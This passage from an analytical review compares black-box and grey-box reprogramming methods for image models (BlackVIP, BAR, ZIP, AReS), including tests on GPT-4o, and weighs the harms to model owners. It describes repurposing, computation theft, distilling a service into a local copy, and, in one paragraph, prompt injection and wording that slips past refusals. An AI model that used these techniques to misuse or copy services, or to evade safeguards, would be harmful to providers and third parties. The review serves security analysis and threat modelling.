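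People who run the model themselves are the most likely to have this kind of access, and they could often compute exact gradients instead. For them, ZOMP mainly saves memory. Training to match photographs with captions took 1.3 gigabytes with ZOMP and 15.5 with exact gradients. ZOMP ranked the right match first 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for exact gradients.

### What a budget of 5,000 queries means

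Park et al. and Ghiasvand et al. both allow 5,000 queries, but they count each measurement of the loss over a batch of images as one query. ZIP's experiments used batches of 128. A commercial service would bill for each image, so 5,000 of these queries would count as up to 640,000. That is about 63 times the 10,230 queries in BAR's best run on Custom Vision. At $1.20 per thousand, a price Clarifai once charged, 640,000 queries would cost $768.

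Counting each batch of images as one query also understates how much training BlackVIP needed. Park and colleagues report that it used 625,000 queries on ImageNet. With sixteen examples of each of 1,000 classes, one pass takes 125 batches, and BlackVIP measures the loss ten times for each batch. Over the 500 passes that Oh and colleagues allowed for ImageNet, this makes exactly the reported 625,000 batches, or 80 million images, which would cost $96,000 at Clarifai's price. On house numbers, which have only 160 training images, the full 5,000 passes would take eight million image queries and cost $9,600.

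These figures cast doubt on a claim in both BlackVIP papers, where Oh and colleagues write that 10,000 queries, costing $12, can roughly double the accuracy of untrained CLIP. Twelve dollars pays for 10,000 single images, enough for fewer than eight updates at their settings. If they counted each batch as one query, as seems likely, the price would be about $1,500.

ZIP's reported gains of about 6 per cent in accuracy and 48 per cent in query efficiency also depend on how Park and colleagues measured them. The accuracy gain is in percentage points over the best of three earlier methods, with each method given sixteen examples per class and 5,000 batches. Averaged over 13 datasets, ZIP scored 63.4 per cent and BlackVIP, the best of the three, scored 56.6. But CLIP with a handwritten description and no training scored 57.3, higher than all three earlier methods. ZIP also started from soft prompts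 derived from other tasks, which may have helped it when queries were few. With 20,000 batches, its lead over the best earlier method shrank to 3.8 points.

Park and colleagues measured query efficiency by counting the queries each method needed to reach a target accuracy. For each dataset, they set the target at the highest accuracy the weakest method reached, so the results show how quickly each method gets to a modest accuracy. On average, ZIP did 48 per cent better than the next method. Ghiasvand and colleagues repeated the test with targets for accuracy on the training images. ZOMP needed 191 batches on average, ZIP 638 and BAR 1,821.

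### The methods compared

The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for the same version of CLIP on the same 13 datasets, with sixteen examples per class. Only figures within a column are directly comparable. Ghiasvand and colleagues ran the tests with 5,000 batches, and Park and colleagues ran those with 20,000. The last column comes from the two BlackVIP papers, in which training lasted hundreds or thousands of passes. It leaves out a dataset of cars that the other papers did not use. BPT-VLM, an earlier method, searches for soft prompts with an evolutionary algorithm instead of estimating gradients.

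| Method | Where the learned values go | Access | Parameters searched | 5,000 batches | 20,000 batches | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training | – | – | 0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| BAR | Frame around the image | Black-box | 37,600 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| BlackVIP | Whole image | Black-box | 9,900 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| BlackVIP-SE | Whole image | Black-box | about 1,000 | – | – | 63.3 |
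| BPT-VLM | Both encoders | Grey-box | 4,000 | 57.5 | 60.9 | – |
| ZIP | Text encoder, at the input | Grey-box | 417 | 62.2 | 64.7 | – |
| ZOMP | Both encoders, nine layers | Grey-box | 11,556, then 46,224 | 68.2 | – | – |

Small differences between these results mean little, because BlackVIP's own average after 5,000 batches was 58.9 per cent in Ghiasvand and colleagues' tests and 56.6 per cent in Park and colleagues'. The BAR entry for 5,000 batches is also for a slightly modified method, in which Ghiasvand and colleagues trained the frame with BlackVIP's estimator.

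For someone with only ordinary access, the results for small budgets are discouraging. After 5,000 batches, BAR's average accuracy was still lower than that of CLIP with no training, and BlackVIP's was less than two points higher. BlackVIP gained more on some tasks where CLIP does poorly, raising accuracy from 19.2 to 30.2 per cent on house numbers and from 15.2 to 29.5 per cent on object counting. It slightly reduced accuracy on food and everyday scenes, which CLIP already recognised fairly well. Testing the model without a program first would therefore help show whether queries are worth paying for.

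Other researchers have tried to make the search over images itself more efficient. Ghiasvand and colleagues mention EffiBlackVIP, a 2025 method that uses pretraining to find a smaller space of visual prompts to search. They did not test it, so the table leaves it out.

Learning only the output side may save more queries than any of these methods. For ten classes with sixteen examples each, the one-pass method of Li and colleagues needs 160 image queries, while a single BlackVIP update on a full batch takes 1,280. But Li and colleagues tested their method on a different set of tasks, so their results do not show how it would rank against BlackVIP or ZOMP.

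## Does it still work on modern commercial models?

In April 2026, Zhang, Cai and colleagues tried BAR and BlackVIP on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. Neither method classified satellite images noticeably better than GPT-4o did when asked directly. Their own method, AReS, was far more accurate and cost 30 cents, but it reprograms a local model trained to imitate the commercial service. Other tests in their paper suggest that most of the accuracy comes from the local model.

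GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is itself an older model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's latest frontier model as of April 2026. There appear to be no published tests of learned programs on general-purpose models released in 2026.

### The same task on three models

The satellite images come from EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 small pictures in ten land-use classes. Fine-tuned models reach 98 to 99 per cent accuracy on it, according to *Balanced Multi-Task Attention for Satellite Image Classification* (2025). Zhang, Cai and colleagues made the task harder by training on only 16 images per class, 160 in all, and tested on 8,100.

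Besides GPT-4o, the experiments used LLaVA, a free model that also answers questions about pictures, and a commercial Clarifai classifier with a fixed list of labels. Accuracies are percentages, and costs cover both training and classifying the test images.

| Method | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai | Clarifai cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, with no program | 40.1 | 59.4 | $14.60 | – | – |
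| BAR | 34.1 | 59.1 | $72.20 | 68.1 | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 39.4 | 60.1 | $101.00 | 72.1 | $67.30 |
| AReS | 73.1 | 87.2 | $0.30 | 83.2 | $0.20 |
| White-box reprogramming | 91.3 | – | – | – | – |

On GPT-4o, BAR and BlackVIP scored within a point of simply asking the model, which is about the margin of error with 8,100 test images. On LLaVA, both scored lower than simply asking.

The Clarifai results look better but are hard to interpret. The classifier does not accept new class names, so there is no figure for its accuracy when given the new classes directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also give no figure for label mapping without a trained program, and mapping alone can account for much of the accuracy on tasks like this. It is therefore unclear how much of the 72.1 per cent accuracy comes from BlackVIP's program.

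### Why the programs may have failed

Zhang, Cai and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o result to the model's robustness. In one example, GPT-4o describes a flower's main features correctly with and without a program on the picture, and even mentions the alteration. BAR and BlackVIP learn from changes in the scores, so they cannot improve a program that doesn't change the scores. For LLaVA, the researchers suggest that the added pattern disturbs the model's learned connection between pictures and words.

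How the researchers obtained the scores may matter as much. GPT-4o and LLaVA answer in text, so the researchers asked for a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each class and used the replies as probabilities. These scores are likely to be round numbers, such as 0.8, and a small change to the program will often leave them the same. The estimated gradient is then zero, as it is when a service rounds its scores heavily. Clarifai returns numerical scores directly, so its results do not have this problem.

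Training on GPT-4o was also short. Judging by the costs, BAR used 32,000 training queries and BlackVIP used 48,000. At BlackVIP's usual ten queries per image in each pass, 48,000 queries would allow 30 passes through the 160 images. On LLaVA, BlackVIP used about ten million queries, enough for about 6,000 passes. Too little training might therefore explain the failure on GPT-4o, but is unlikely to explain the one on LLaVA.

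In the white-box test on LLaVA, which used exact gradients, a program reached 91.3 per cent, more than 50 points above asking the model directly. LLaVA can clearly respond to a program, but BAR and BlackVIP did not find a good one. The same could be true of GPT-4o, but only OpenAI has the gradients needed to find out. An outsider could at least check how often GPT-4o's stated scores change when the program does, which would help to show whether the model is robust to reprogramming or rounding is hiding small changes in its scores.

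### Reprogramming a local copy

AReS avoids the search altogether. It works in four steps.

1. Send each training image to the service once, without a program, and record the scores.
2. Run the same images through a local encoder and add one new layer on top. Train only this layer, so that its scores match those of the service.
3. Learn a program for the local model from the labelled images, using exact gradients.
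4. Classify new images with the local model and the program.

Step 2, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues call priming, minimises

−(s₁ log l₁ + … + s_K log l_K)

where s is the service's list of scores for an image, l is the local model's list and K is the number of classes. Suppose the service returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes and the local model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.89. It reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the two lists are identical. With ten classes and an encoder that describes each image by 768 numbers, the layer has 10 × 769 = 7,690 weights, few enough to train in minutes.

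Priming copies the service on a small scale, but the service's labels don't have to include the target classes. If the service only has ImageNet labels, the new layer learns which scores the service gives to, say, pictures of flowers, and Bayesian-guided mapping then translates those scores into types of flower. Priming doesn't use the true labels, so the reprogrammer can add unlabelled images, which steadily improved accuracy on EuroSAT.

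In the GPT-4o test, AReS sent the model 160 ordinary satellite pictures at $0.0018 each, but never sent it the program. The 87.2 per cent accuracy is that of a reprogrammed local model, so it doesn't show that anyone can reprogram GPT-4o.

### Results on ten datasets

The most extensive comparison uses CLIP as the service, again with 16 examples of each class. The local encoder is a ViT-B/16, a common type of image model, trained on ImageNet. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column shows the accuracy a program reaches with exact gradients from CLIP itself.

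| Dataset | CLIP, no program | BAR | BlackVIP | AReS | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Textures | 43.9 | 46.8 | 45.3 | 48.2 | 62.0 |
| Human actions | 66.9 | 64.2 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 74.0 |
| Food101 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 68.8 | 81.6 |
| Traffic signs | 21.0 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 39.4 | 65.1 |
| EuroSAT | 47.9 | 77.3 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 |
| Pets | 89.1 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 90.7 |
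| Cars | 65.2 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 43.2 | 66.2 |
| Scenes | 62.6 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 62.8 | 66.7 |
| House numbers | 17.9 | 34.6 | 44.4 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Average | 57.2 | 61.4 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 74.4 |

AReS needed about 17,000 queries for all ten datasets, while BlackVIP used 754 million for training and testing. Training took under four hours with AReS and 198 with BlackVIP. The gain in accuracy is less impressive, since AReS beat BlackVIP on five datasets and lost on the other five. Its higher average comes mainly from flowers, traffic signs, satellite images and house numbers.

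AReS scored 17 points lower than CLIP with no program on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, and 22 points lower on Cars. Programs do little for these tasks. Even with exact gradients, a program lowered CLIP's accuracy on Food101 by four points and raised it on Cars by only one. AReS does even worse because it replaces CLIP with a local model that is less able to recognize dishes and cars, and a new layer trained on a few thousand images can't make up the difference.

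Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore offer a variant that compares the two models after priming. It keeps the local model if its expected accuracy is close to the service's, and otherwise pays for the service without a program. On these ten datasets, it used CLIP for Food101 and Cars and averaged 69.3 per cent. This is a sensible approach for users, but nearly four points of that average come from using CLIP without reprogramming on those two datasets.

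### How much does the service contribute?

A reprogrammer with a local encoder could also skip the service. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested several ways to do this on EuroSAT. A program for the local model, combined with label mapping, reached 70.6 per cent accuracy. A new last layer trained on the true labels, with no program, reached 73.8 per cent. Using the program and the new layer together reached 80.1 per cent, seven points better than BlackVIP with CLIP as the service.

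The table compares this with AReS for each service on the same 160 training images, assuming the local encoder was the same throughout.

| Source of the scores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.1 |
| None (local program and last layer, true labels only) | 80.1 |
| Clarifai | 83.2 |
| CLIP | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.2 |

Imitating GPT-4o raised the local model's score by seven points over what it achieved alone, while imitating LLaVA lowered it by seven. Imitating CLIP, which anyone can download for free, helped nearly as much as imitating GPT-4o. Someone who downloads CLIP can also reprogram it directly with exact gradients, which gave the best result on this task, 90.9 per cent.

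It is unclear why imitation helps. CLIP classifies only 47.9 per cent of the images correctly, and the primed local model gets 45.6 per cent right before the program is added. Yet with the program in place, the primed layer does better than one trained on the true labels. CLIP's scores may contain useful information about which classes resemble each other, or they may keep the layer from overfitting 160 images. Priming with scores from a free model of similar quality, or with blurred versions of the true labels, would show whether the information in the service's scores matters.

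The choice of local encoder affected accuracy more than the choice of service. The four versions of CLIP used as the service scored between 32.6 and 47.9 per cent on their own. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, AReS scored between 81.8 and 85.7 per cent across the four, with an average of 82.9. Switching to a weaker local encoder, a ResNet 50, lowered that average to 68.1.

The benefit also depends on what the service returns. When CLIP's output was cut to the top label and its score, AReS fell to 80.1 per cent, the same as training locally without the service. With the label but no score, it fell to 70.7 per cent, which is worse than training locally.

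All methods get worse with fewer examples, but by different amounts. At four images per class, AReS scored 66.1 per cent and local training 59.7, so the service still added about six points. BlackVIP did best, at 69.3, although Zhang, Cai and colleagues write that AReS led at every training-set size. They acknowledge elsewhere that AReS can fall behind when there are fewer than eight examples per class.

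Another set of tests used full training sets, with an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the service and a smaller classifier as the local model. Reprogramming only the local model gave an average accuracy of 45.3 per cent over the ten datasets. BlackVIP, which had the same local encoder and made up to 2.6 billion queries to the service, averaged 34.8 per cent. AReS averaged 50.4 per cent, five points more than reprogramming the local model alone. With ResNet 50 as the local model, priming added only two points. Those gains required one query for each of about 216,000 training images, which would cost roughly $260 at the price Clarifai charged in the EuroSAT test.

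Still, the service's knowledge does seem to carry over in some cases. On the flower dataset, 34.6 per cent of the images were ones that only the reprogrammed service classified correctly. AReS got more than half of these right, but almost none of the 26.7 per cent that both models had got wrong. If the gain had come just from training another layer, more of it would probably have been among the images that both models got wrong.

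A paid service is most useful when it can do something that no free model can, as in medicine. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested such a case with DermCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin diseases, and a local encoder trained only on everyday pictures. DermCLIP alone classified 62.5 per cent of skin lesions correctly, compared with 63.2 per cent for BlackVIP and 63.6 per cent for AReS. The local encoder probably could not represent the details that DermCLIP relies on, so training it to imitate DermCLIP's answers did not help much.

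### What the theorem assumes

Zhang, Cai and colleagues support AReS with a theorem about the expected loss of the two models on the new task. Let R_L be the loss of the local model with its best program, and R_S the loss of the service with its own best program. The theorem is

R_L − ε ≤ R_S ≤ R_L

Here ε is the upper limit on the average difference between the two models' logits, summed over all classes. If the local loss is 0.9 and ε is 0.5, the service's loss is between 0.4 and 0.9.

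The left-hand side follows from a property of cross-entropy. Changing one logit by a small amount changes the loss by no more than that amount, so two models with similar logits must have similar losses. This is correct, but it requires the logits to be close after each model has received its own program. Priming only makes the two models similar before that, on images without programs. The theorem therefore assumes what a customer would want to know, and the customer cannot check it because the service does not return logits.

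The right-hand side is an assumption that the service is at least as good as the local model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues call this natural, since there would otherwise be little reason to use the service, but several of their own results suggest otherwise. When the service was an older classifier, ResNet 101, AReS beat white-box reprogramming of the service on nine of the ten datasets. On flowers, it scored 51.3 per cent against 42.3. These are accuracies and the theorem concerns losses, but the results are hard to reconcile with the assumption.

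The most extreme example is ImageNet, where CLIP scored 66.7 per cent with no program and 67.4 with white-box reprogramming, while AReS scored 80.1. Zhang, Cai and colleagues attribute AReS's result to the combined strengths of the two models. But the local encoder was originally trained on ImageNet, so it had already learned the task from far more than 16 examples per class, and CLIP may have contributed nothing.

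A free model can also classify images better than a famous commercial one. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-4o's accuracy on ImageNet at 77.2 per cent. OpenCLIP, a freely available version of CLIP, scored 84.4 per cent without training on the task, and the best specialist model scored 90.9 per cent. GPT-4o can do many things that OpenCLIP can't, but someone who only wants to sort pictures may not need them.

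### A program that still goes through the service

Zhang, Niu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AReS, published a different method called BETA in the same month. BETA adds a program to each picture before sending the picture to the service, but it calculates changes to the program on a small local model. It was designed for poor-quality pictures, such as blurred or low-contrast photographs, and uses no labels.

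Borrowing the local model's gradient directly does not work. When the researchers compared the gradients of different models for the same pictures, the similarity was about 0.0006 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means none in common. BETA instead mixes the two models' scores:

mixed score = 0.4 × local score + 0.6 × service score

If the local model gives two classes 0.6 and 0.4 and the service gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the mixture is 0.78 and 0.22. BETA adjusts the program to concentrate the mixture's score on one class, treating the service's scores as fixed. This pushes the local model towards confident answers that agree with the service. To stop the program from destroying the picture, BETA ignores images on which the local model is too uncertain and penalises programs that change the local model's answers a lot.

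On damaged ImageNet photographs, BETA raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 classifier from 55.5 to 62.6 per cent with one query per picture. The best method that searched by querying the classifier reached 56.0. The local model alone scored 39.5, and mixing the two models' scores without a program gave 54.2, so the gain appears to come from the program.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues also tried BETA on a Clarifai model with low-contrast photographs. It raised accuracy by 5.2 points for $0.40, while a search by direct queries cost over $100 for a similar gain. But $0.40 paid for only about 120 pictures, so the gain was roughly six more pictures classified correctly. BETA's 17.1-point gain with a $100 budget is much more convincing.

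These tests changed only the quality of the pictures and kept the same classes, so the service was still performing its original task. EuroSAT is closer to a new task. With CLIP as the service and no labelled examples, BETA raised accuracy on it from 42.0 to 53.3 per cent, which is still far below the 80.1 per cent that local training achieved with 160 labels.

### Do programs still matter when a model takes instructions?

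GPT-4o needs no program to attempt a new task, since the user can describe it in words. In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues expect written instructions to become more important as models grow. Instructions work through any interface that accepts text and need no training. They estimate that learned prompts and programs typically need hundreds or thousands of examples, so instructions may be the better choice when labels are scarce, even if a good program could eventually do better. A program is also tied to the model it was written for, sometimes to one version, and an owner's update can make it useless.

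Ye and colleagues also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to changes in their inputs. If Zhang, Cai and colleagues are right about GPT-4o's robustness, this may hold for words and examples but not for pixel patterns. The features that make a model good at following instructions could then make it harder to reprogram.

Text prompts alone also have limits. In *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning*, Mallya, Gigi and colleagues (2025) asked Google's newer Gemini 2.5 to classify EuroSAT images, and it got 66.3 per cent right. Adding pictures made from other wavelengths of light, with an explanation of each, raised this to 69.1 per cent. They note that classes such as "annual crop" and "permanent crop" are hard to tell apart for a model that has never been shown which is which. Searching for better wording does not always help. In the ten-dataset comparison, a method that used GPT-4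 to rewrite CLIP's text prompts averaged 54.5 per cent, less than CLIP with its usual prompts, and cost about $110 in GPT-4 fees.

Users can supply what is missing by putting labelled pictures in the prompt. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) did this with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*. On 300 EuroSAT images, its accuracy rose from 55.4 per cent with no examples to 84.2 with the best number of examples. Given a margin of error of about four points, this is level with AReS's 87.2. Zhang, Cai and colleagues compared their method with GPT-4o without showing it the 160 labelled images they already had, so their 28-point gain looks larger than it would against a user who put those images in the prompt.

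Examples in the prompt work well only when there are many of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Jiang and colleagues also tested, gained 38 points on EuroSAT with up to 1,000 examples, but only about seven points with ten examples. The examples also make each query more expensive, because the user has to send them every time. If the price rises in proportion to the number of images, classifying 8,100 pictures one at a time on GPT-4o, with 160 examples in each prompt, would cost about $2,300. Putting 50 new pictures in each prompt would reduce this to about $61. AReS, or any other local model, classifies the pictures without further fees.

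On medical images, neither words nor examples in the prompt were enough. With the best number of examples, GPT-4o classified 53.6 per cent of pictures correctly in a test with seven skin diseases, and 37.5 per cent in one with four categories of eye disease, where guessing would give 25 per cent. AReS reached 63.6 per cent on skin pictures from the same collection, but it used DermCLIP, a model specialised in skin diseases that scored 62.5 per cent without a program, so the result does not show that a program beats examples in the prompt. Some services, such as Clarifai's classifier, also accept no instructions, so a customer who wants a new task can only change the picture, reinterpret the labels or train a model locally.

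## What can the owner of the model lose?

An owner who charges for every query usually earns money when someone reprograms the model. The fees cover many times over the small cost of the computation, which is the loss the 2018 paper warned about. The owner can lose money if access is free, or if a customer copies part of what the model can do and then stops paying. A harmful use can also damage the owner's reputation, no matter how much the user paid.

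### Stolen computation

Elsayed and colleagues named theft of computing power as the most direct harm. In their example, an attacker reprograms an online photo service's image classifier to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and uses the answers to open spam accounts. The photo service loses only the computation, while most of the damage falls on the websites and the people who receive the spam.

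*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a list compiled at Microsoft and Harvard, describes the CAPTCHA case as hypothetical. The idea has nevertheless spread to security consultants. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* includes reprogramming as a way for attackers to use a public model's computing power for another machine-learning task.

The word "theft" may overstate what the attacker gets. A reprogrammer receives the classifier's answers but cannot access the computer running it to read files or run other software. Elsayed and colleagues compared reprogramming to parasitic computing, in which one machine gets others on a network to do its calculations by exploiting the rules for exchanging messages.

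Timings from Zhang, Cai and colleagues' experiments suggest how much the computation is worth. With the free model CLIP standing in for a paid service, BlackVIP made 754 million queries in about 198 hours on a single graphics card. That is 3.8 million queries an hour, even though the card was also doing BlackVIP's own calculations. If renting the card cost $5 an hour, 1,000 queries would cost about a seventh of a cent, compared with the $1.50 Google charges.

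The table applies the same rate to three training runs described earlier. It assumes that the hidden model is about as large as this version of CLIP.

| Training run | Queries | Fee at a commercial price | Computing cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, autism on Custom Vision | 10,230 | $20.46 | about 1 cent |
| Counting squares, Inception V3 | 20 million | $22,500 | $26 |
| BlackVIP, ten datasets | 754 million | $905,000 | $990 |

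Besides computation, the owner pays for staff, storage and idle machines, but the fees are around a thousand times the cost of the computation, which leaves a lot of room for these other expenses. An image classifier does the same arithmetic for every picture of a given size, so a picture with a program on it costs the owner no more to process than any other, and at these prices the owner profits from the reprogrammer's queries.

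Given the same figures, nobody would pay for queries just to get computing power. Renting a card at $5 an hour would cost more than the queries only if the card processed fewer than one image a second. Someone who wants to solve CAPTCHAs and has enough labelled examples to train a program could use those examples to train a free model instead.

Theft makes more sense when the extra queries cost nothing, but the owner still loses little. Google's free allowance of 1,000 images a month would let someone with eleven accounts repeat the Custom Vision run in a month without paying. The owner would lose at most $20 in fees and about a cent's worth of computation. A photo service that charges a flat fee, or nothing, has no price per image to discourage heavy use, so a reprogrammer could send millions of pictures. But such a service may show users only albums or search results, not the scores needed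 to train a program. The attacker would then have to train the program on another model and hope it also worked on the photo service.

When a model runs on a customer's phone or camera, reprogramming it uses the customer's battery and none of the developer's computing power. The developer might lose a sale if the customer gets a second function out of a model licensed for one. But someone who has the device can often access the model's weights, and then has better options than black-box reprogramming.

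Attackers do steal computation from AI services, but by a simpler method that requires no reprogramming. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit research organisation, describes thieves who break into customers' accounts and resell the access. The July 2026 version marks this kind of resale as "Realized", the highest of its three levels of maturity. The account holder may get the bill, in which case the owner of the model still receives its fee.

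In their 2018 paper, Elsayed and colleagues also speculated about a more serious kind of theft. Some recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and keep a memory, can in principle carry out any computation. If an attacker found programs for a few simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, the attacker might be able to combine them to run arbitrary software. The researchers did not test this, and it would be an inefficient way to get computing power because each elementary operation would require a pass through a neural network.

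### Uses the owner forbids or never tested

Besides theft, Elsayed and colleagues saw a major danger that someone could use a model for a task that breaks the provider's ethical rules. The owner may object to such use even if the reprogrammer pays in full.

The BAR experiments show how far a new use can be from the original one. Clarifai's moderation model, reprogrammed to recognise autism, was at best 67.3 per cent accurate, which would be dangerous in a clinic. If 20 of every 1,000 people screened had autism, and the model were right 67 per cent of the time both for them and for everyone else, it would correctly flag 13 of the 20 but wrongly flag 323 of the other 980. Only 4 per cent of the people flagged would have autism.

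The owner could not notice these errors from the answers alone, because the service returns scores for labels such as "drugs" and "explicit nudity", and the mapping that turns them into a diagnosis is on the reprogrammer's computer. The moderation model has not failed at anything its owner promised. The reprogrammer chose the task, collected the examples, decided that the accuracy was good enough and gave the result to a patient. The reprogrammer therefore seems mainly responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

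The owner's liability is less clear if the owner knew about the medical use and kept selling access. Also, if the owner updates the model, a program written for the old version may give worse diagnoses without any error message. The owner made no promise to keep the old version, and the reprogrammer may not know that it has been replaced. How a court would divide the liability would depend on the contract and the country's law on medical products.

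An owner who wants to forbid such uses has to rely mainly on contracts, because the reprogrammer does not break into anything. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether each attack on their list violates the usual technical rules of access. They concluded that reprogramming does not, since the attacker needs no special privileges and submits pictures just as any other user does. They had noticed that software developers and lawyers tended to think of attacks on machine learning as versions of familiar ones, such as copying data out of a company's systems. Reprogramming differs from data theft because the customer steals no files or passwords and only uses the service for another purpose.

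Microsoft's guidance for its engineers, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges a "gray area" in which customers have permission to use a model but use it inappropriately. It advises engineers to ask whether an outsider could build a façade around a model, repurpose it, and harm Microsoft or its customers. Its example is a facial recognition service with weak access controls, which outsiders build into an app for making deepfakes. Unlike reprogramming, this ordinary misuse does not require a learned program, but the harm to the owner is much the same. A company can lose public trust if people learn that its model is part of a harmful product, even if the company was paid for every query.

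Whether reprogramming adds to this danger depends on what the person could do without it. Reprogramming a moderation model to classify brain scans gives them no advantage if a support vector machine on a laptop does equally well. Face recognition is a more sensitive task, but in Tsai and colleagues' test a network trained from scratch did almost as well as BAR, so a person with the same photographs did not need anyone else's model. The danger would be greater if someone could reprogram a hidden model to do something harmful that no free model could do. None of the experiments on commercial services described so far includes such a case.

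Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers might turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots. For models that follow instructions, attackers can now attempt this through prompt injection instead of reprogramming. They plant written instructions in material that the assistant will read. ATLAS gives prompt injection its highest maturity rating as well. Owners train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wording that gets past the refusals. An ordinary image classifier returns scores for any picture it receives, so a reprogrammer can use it against the owner's intentions without having to bypass a safeguard.

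### The customer who copies the model and leaves

BAR and BlackVIP send every new image to the service, even after training, so the owner keeps earning money as long as anyone uses the program. AReS sends each training image once and does everything else on a local model. In the satellite-image test on GPT-4o, OpenAI earned $101 from BlackVIP and 30 cents from AReS. Another million images would cost $1,800 in fees with any method that queries GPT-4o for each one, and nothing with AReS.

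The customer also no longer depends on the owner's permission. Zhang, Cai and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the finished model works without an internet connection, for example in remote places. Closing the customer's account also has no effect on a model already on the customer's computer.

This comes close to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. Zhang, Cai and colleagues say that their first step, priming, is mechanically similar and takes its loss function from research on distillation, but they see two fundamental differences. Distillation aims to produce a finished model that performs well, while priming only prepares the local model for reprogramming. Distillation also typically requires both models to have the same set of labels, while priming works even when the service's labels are unrelated to the new task.

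Neither difference matters much to the owner, because the customer stops paying whether the imitation is the final step or the first of two. The point about labels is also weaker than it sounds, because the local model learns to produce the service's own labels during priming. The two models therefore share a set of labels, as in ordinary distillation, and the translation into the new task's classes comes later.

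ATLAS has an entry for copying a model through its interface. The attacker collects the model's answers and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline, and may do so to avoid paying for each query. Priming follows the same steps for the same financial benefit, but it copies less. ATLAS describes a working copy of a private model, whereas AReS imitates the service only on pictures like those of the new task.

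The imitation in the GPT-4o test is narrow, because 160 satellite images could not give anyone the model's general abilities. The service returned ten scores for each image, or 1,600 numbers in all. The new layer of the local model alone has 7,690 weights, and the encoder, which the reprogrammer downloaded, has millions more. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an attack on BigML, a company that hosts machine-learning models, in which researchers used 1,150 queries over ten minutes to recover a credit-scoring model that was small enough to copy in full.

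The owner's loss from copying depends on what the customer could have done without the service. Local training on the same 160 labels reached 80.1 per cent accuracy, and imitating GPT-4o raised this to 87.2. A customer satisfied with 80 per cent had no need to pay OpenAI. One who needed 87 per cent got the extra seven points for 30 cents, and OpenAI lost whatever that customer would have gone on paying for a similar result. The loss from one such customer is small, but it could add up if many customers with steady, narrow tasks did the same.

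Owners of specialised models may have more to lose, because a narrow task can be all they sell. If a company's only product grades photographs of skin lesions, a copy that works only on skin lesions still reproduces everything the company sells. The only test of this kind is ambiguous. AReS was slightly more accurate than the specialised model DermCLIP used alone, so a customer could have stopped using DermCLIP without losing accuracy, but that result may be due mostly to the reprogrammer's own labels.

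Larger-scale copying is already a practical concern. According to MITRE, attackers can run big distillation campaigns through companies that resell access to the most advanced models. These resellers spread the queries over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes the traffic hard to detect and block. Such a campaign threatens much more of an owner's income than AReS does, because the attackers aim to reproduce abilities that the owner sells to everyone. AReS uses a similar method, and a reprogrammer could move towards copying on that scale by priming with more images, which need no labels.

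### How official threat lists rate it

Security organisations publish lists of threats to help companies decide what to guard against. Microsoft gave reprogramming its own entry and a high rating in its 2019 guidance, but reprogramming is missing from two important later lists.

| List | Reprogramming | Copying a model |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 2019 | Harms integrity and availability | Harms confidentiality |
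| Marshall and colleagues, 2019 | Important to Critical | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate |
| Microsoft, 2023 | No entry | Critical, Important or Low, depending on how secret the model is |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | No entry in the index of attacks | A privacy attack |

Marshall and colleagues rated reprogramming above model copying, but they called it a form of abuse and thought Microsoft would be more likely to disable the offender's account than to open a security investigation. In a companion list for sorting reports of security flaws, they also treat it as a reason to close an account. The high rating probably reflects the deepfake app in their example, since a program that counts squares is unlikely to be rated critical.

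Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a newer scale that its security team uses to judge reported flaws. Microsoft rates model copying as Critical if the model's design or weights are confidential, but the scale does not mention reprogramming. The nearest category covers altered inputs that make a model give incorrect outputs. Microsoft rates these Critical or Important if they expose another user's data or let the attacker act on that user's behalf. If they only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats them as content issues and assesses them separately. A program added to a picture exposes no one else's data, so it would presumably fall into this last group.

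*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the American standards agency NIST, divides attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, mainly by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy. For generative models it adds another category, misuse. Cisco, one of whose researchers co-wrote the report, explains misuse as repurposing a model's abilities for malicious ends, such as producing harmful content. This is close to what Elsayed and colleagues feared in 2018, but the category does not extend to classifiers. The report concentrates on the most widely studied attacks that currently work and does not aim to be complete, so the omission does not prove that reprogramming is harmless.

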